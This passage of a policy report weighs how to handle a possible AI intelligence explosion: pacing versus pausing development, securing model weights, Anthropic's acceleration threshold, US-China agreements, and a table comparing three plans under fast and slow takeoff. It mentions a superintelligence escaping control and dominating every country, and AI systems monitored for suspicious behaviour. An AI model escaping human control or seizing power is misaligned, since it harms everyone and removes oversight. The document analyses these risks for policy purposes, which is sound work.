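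War becomes more likely partly because nobody can count AI systems the way they count missiles. Each side may overestimate its own strength, and one side may enter a crisis without knowing that hackers have compromised its weapons. Countries that fear falling behind might also let computers decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Rendall and colleagues note that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack. Doubts about whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent therefore don't remove this danger.

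The risk of losing control is different because it threatens the winner too. Racing gives companies and governments a reason to cut safety work, and a superintelligence that escaped could dominate every country. This is the strongest objection to racing in a fast takeoff, where there may be no second attempt. In a slow takeoff, the main problem with racing is that winning is worth less, since a leader that can't dominate its rivals has accepted more danger for a few months of extra profit and influence.

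Anthropic's strategy shows how hard it is to lead without racing. Its chief executive describes a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same, while its safety standards remain far too low.

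### Pausing or pacing AI development

Amodei thought a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying them for alignment problems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he had changed his mind about slowing down, because AI was speeding up its own development and current models had become an excellent source of evidence about what can go wrong. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

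Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each model safe, without stopping training altogether. His first step is to let independent evaluators work inside every leading company with roughly the access of an employee, which Anthropic committed to do unilaterally. The second is for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. The last is to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible.

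Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf objects that the industry can't be trusted to restrain itself, especially when the company calling for restraint is winning. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. Amodei had compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties.

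Amodei's November essay partly meets this objection by proposing legislation that would let the government block dangerous models, including ones a company uses only internally. Companies would also have to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors.

The waiting period sets a minimum length for each round of self-improvement. In Christiano's illustration of accelerating research, ten doublings fit into a single year. If progress stopped for 60 days after each doubling, all ten would take about 32 months (an original calculation). In practice, the company's older models would continue the research during the wait, so the delay would be much shorter.

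Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that delay. In the AI Futures Project's model, waiting 60 to 90 days after every improvement, starting in January 2027, postpones a superhuman AI researcher by about two months and AI that can do nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would postpone these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if the company kept it up throughout takeoff. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues gains only two or three days. These are median estimates with wide uncertainty, but they suggest that the proposed limits are much too weak to provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

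Lifland would go much further by pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far more time than the American lead provides.

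Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable." He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are too great to give up, and that it is possible to build AI safely. The disagreement over pausing is largely about how hard alignment is. If alignment needs one more year, a domestic slowdown and export controls might provide that time, but if it needs ten, no slowdown that leaves out China will be long enough.

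Another argument is that a pause could make takeoff faster. The forum post *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out the case that takeoff is more likely to be slow if it starts early, and that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. One reason to expect a faster takeoff after a pause is that chips would accumulate. If their number doubled each year, developers would have four times as many after a two-year pause. A pause that also limited the supply of chips would avoid much of this problem but would be harder to negotiate.

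### Securing the weights first

In November 2026 Christiano gave a different reason to pause. According to Patel's summary of their interview, he wants companies to stop making algorithmic progress until they can protect their models' weights and their research secrets. He recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion would quite probably reach a point where people could no longer control the AI. A company that saw this coming would want to slow down. But if China could steal the weights, it might continue from where the company had stopped, so slowing down would no longer prevent the danger. A later pause therefore depends on good security. He also doubts that companies' methods of assessing risk are good enough to show them when to stop, a problem that security does not solve.

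The main difficulty is that companies could not protect themselves against a determined state within a few months, so a pause that lasted until they could might use up the whole American lead. The best answer is that a rival who stole today's models would gain very good research assistants but not a superintelligence, while a later theft would be much worse. Requiring companies to do automated AI research on isolated networks, as GovAI suggests, could also reduce the risk.

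Security is useful in a slow takeoff too, because it keeps dangerous models away from criminals as well as governments. But it also makes research more secret, and so harder for the public to monitor. Independent evaluators inside the company would help with that.

### Thresholds for accelerated research

A threshold lets a company keep working while committing it to act when the danger increases. Anthropic's threshold for dramatically accelerated research is the best-documented example. According to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, one of two ways to meet it is to have a model that could replace all of a company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest model does not seem close to doing this.

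The other is to "observe or expect" the doubled pace of progress described earlier. The pace must also be double what Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Automated research must plausibly cause a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

People disagree about when Anthropic crossed the line. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed it by 15 July, but added that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment on 6 November that Anthropic had now crossed it.

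Four days later, in a filing for its sale of shares, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the future models it expected, not on what it had seen in current models. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day before the filing, Anthropic had said, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other a forecast. But Zinner notes that Anthropic has not said which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

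Acting on a forecast makes sense because test results arrive after the research that produced them. Suppose progress is already twice as fast as it used to be, and its pace doubles with each further year's worth of progress at the old rate. A company that waits six months for better evidence will see 1.7 years' worth of progress, and will then have less than three months before the total reaches ten years' worth. (This is an original calculation.) Anthropic has good reason to worry about such a delay, because it admitted in a filing on 2 November that it had identified a significant past acceleration only after it happened.

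Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, more systematic tests of alignment and further public risk reports. None of these measures is a pause. The company recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Better monitoring could give people time to decide what else to do if takeoff is slow, but if it is fast, they might see more of what is happening and still have too little time to respond.

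GovAI recommends that companies report how much of their AI research is automated and how quickly their models are improving, so that governments have this information too. Anthropic, for example, reported that by August AI was completing 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

### International agreements

An agreement between the United States and China could remove the main objection to slowing down, which is that the other side will carry on. It would also help in a slow takeoff, when many countries would have powerful systems. But negotiations take time, and *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) quotes the Chan-led GovAI paper's warning that "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". To be useful in a fast takeoff, an agreement has to be in place, or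 at least ready to sign, before the takeoff begins.

Verification is probably the hardest part. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they will find it much harder to tell from outside whether its chips are serving customers or improving the next model. IFP therefore recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to check compliance. Countries can do this work before they decide whether they want a slowdown.

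The politics of late 2026 were not encouraging. *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reported that the US president refused in early October, despite some progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. According to Amodei, the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful but much less than an agreement to slow down. At home, Trump and six technology companies had signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary.

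### Three plans compared

The next table compares three plans in an example invented for this report. Each figure is the chance that nobody loses control of a dangerous AI or uses one to take over the world. "Fast" here means that AI abilities rise too quickly for people to learn from weaker systems and that the first superintelligence determines the outcome, whether or not economic growth jumps.

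| Plan | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Race to build AGI first | 40% | 33% |
| Carry on, and learn from failures in weaker systems | 20% | 77% |
| Secure the weights and slow down before going further | 45% | 59% |

Racing in a fast takeoff has a 40% chance of success because the racer has an 80% chance of finishing first and a 50% chance of controlling what it builds. The 50% figure is generous, since Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. In a slow takeoff, five hurried developers must all keep control, and each has an 80% chance of doing so.

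Learning from failures raises each developer's chance of success to 95% in a slow takeoff. It works badly in a fast one, because there are few failures to learn from and untested methods have only a 20% chance of working.

The third plan assumes a 50% chance that the slowdown holds. If it does, the extra time raises the chance of success to 70% in a fast takeoff, and each developer's chance to 97% in a slow one. If the slowdown collapses, the chance of success is 20% in a fast takeoff, and a slow takeoff leads to the same hurried competition as before.

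The third plan, slowing down first, is never much worse than the others, but it is not always the best. With these numbers, it beats learning from failures only if the probability of a fast takeoff is above 42%. Kokotajlo, who puts the probability of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50%, would therefore slow down first, while Erdil, who puts it at about 20%, would carry on and learn from failures.

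That disagreement nearly disappears if the slowdown is more reliable. If it has an 80% chance of holding, the third plan succeeds 60% of the time in a fast takeoff and 75% in a slow one, and it is the better choice whenever a fast takeoff is more than about 5% likely. If the slowdown has only a 30% chance of holding, the third plan succeeds 35% of the time in a fast takeoff, and racing does better in that case. Better security and ways of checking what rivals are doing could therefore change the choice of plan even if nobody learns more about takeoff speed.
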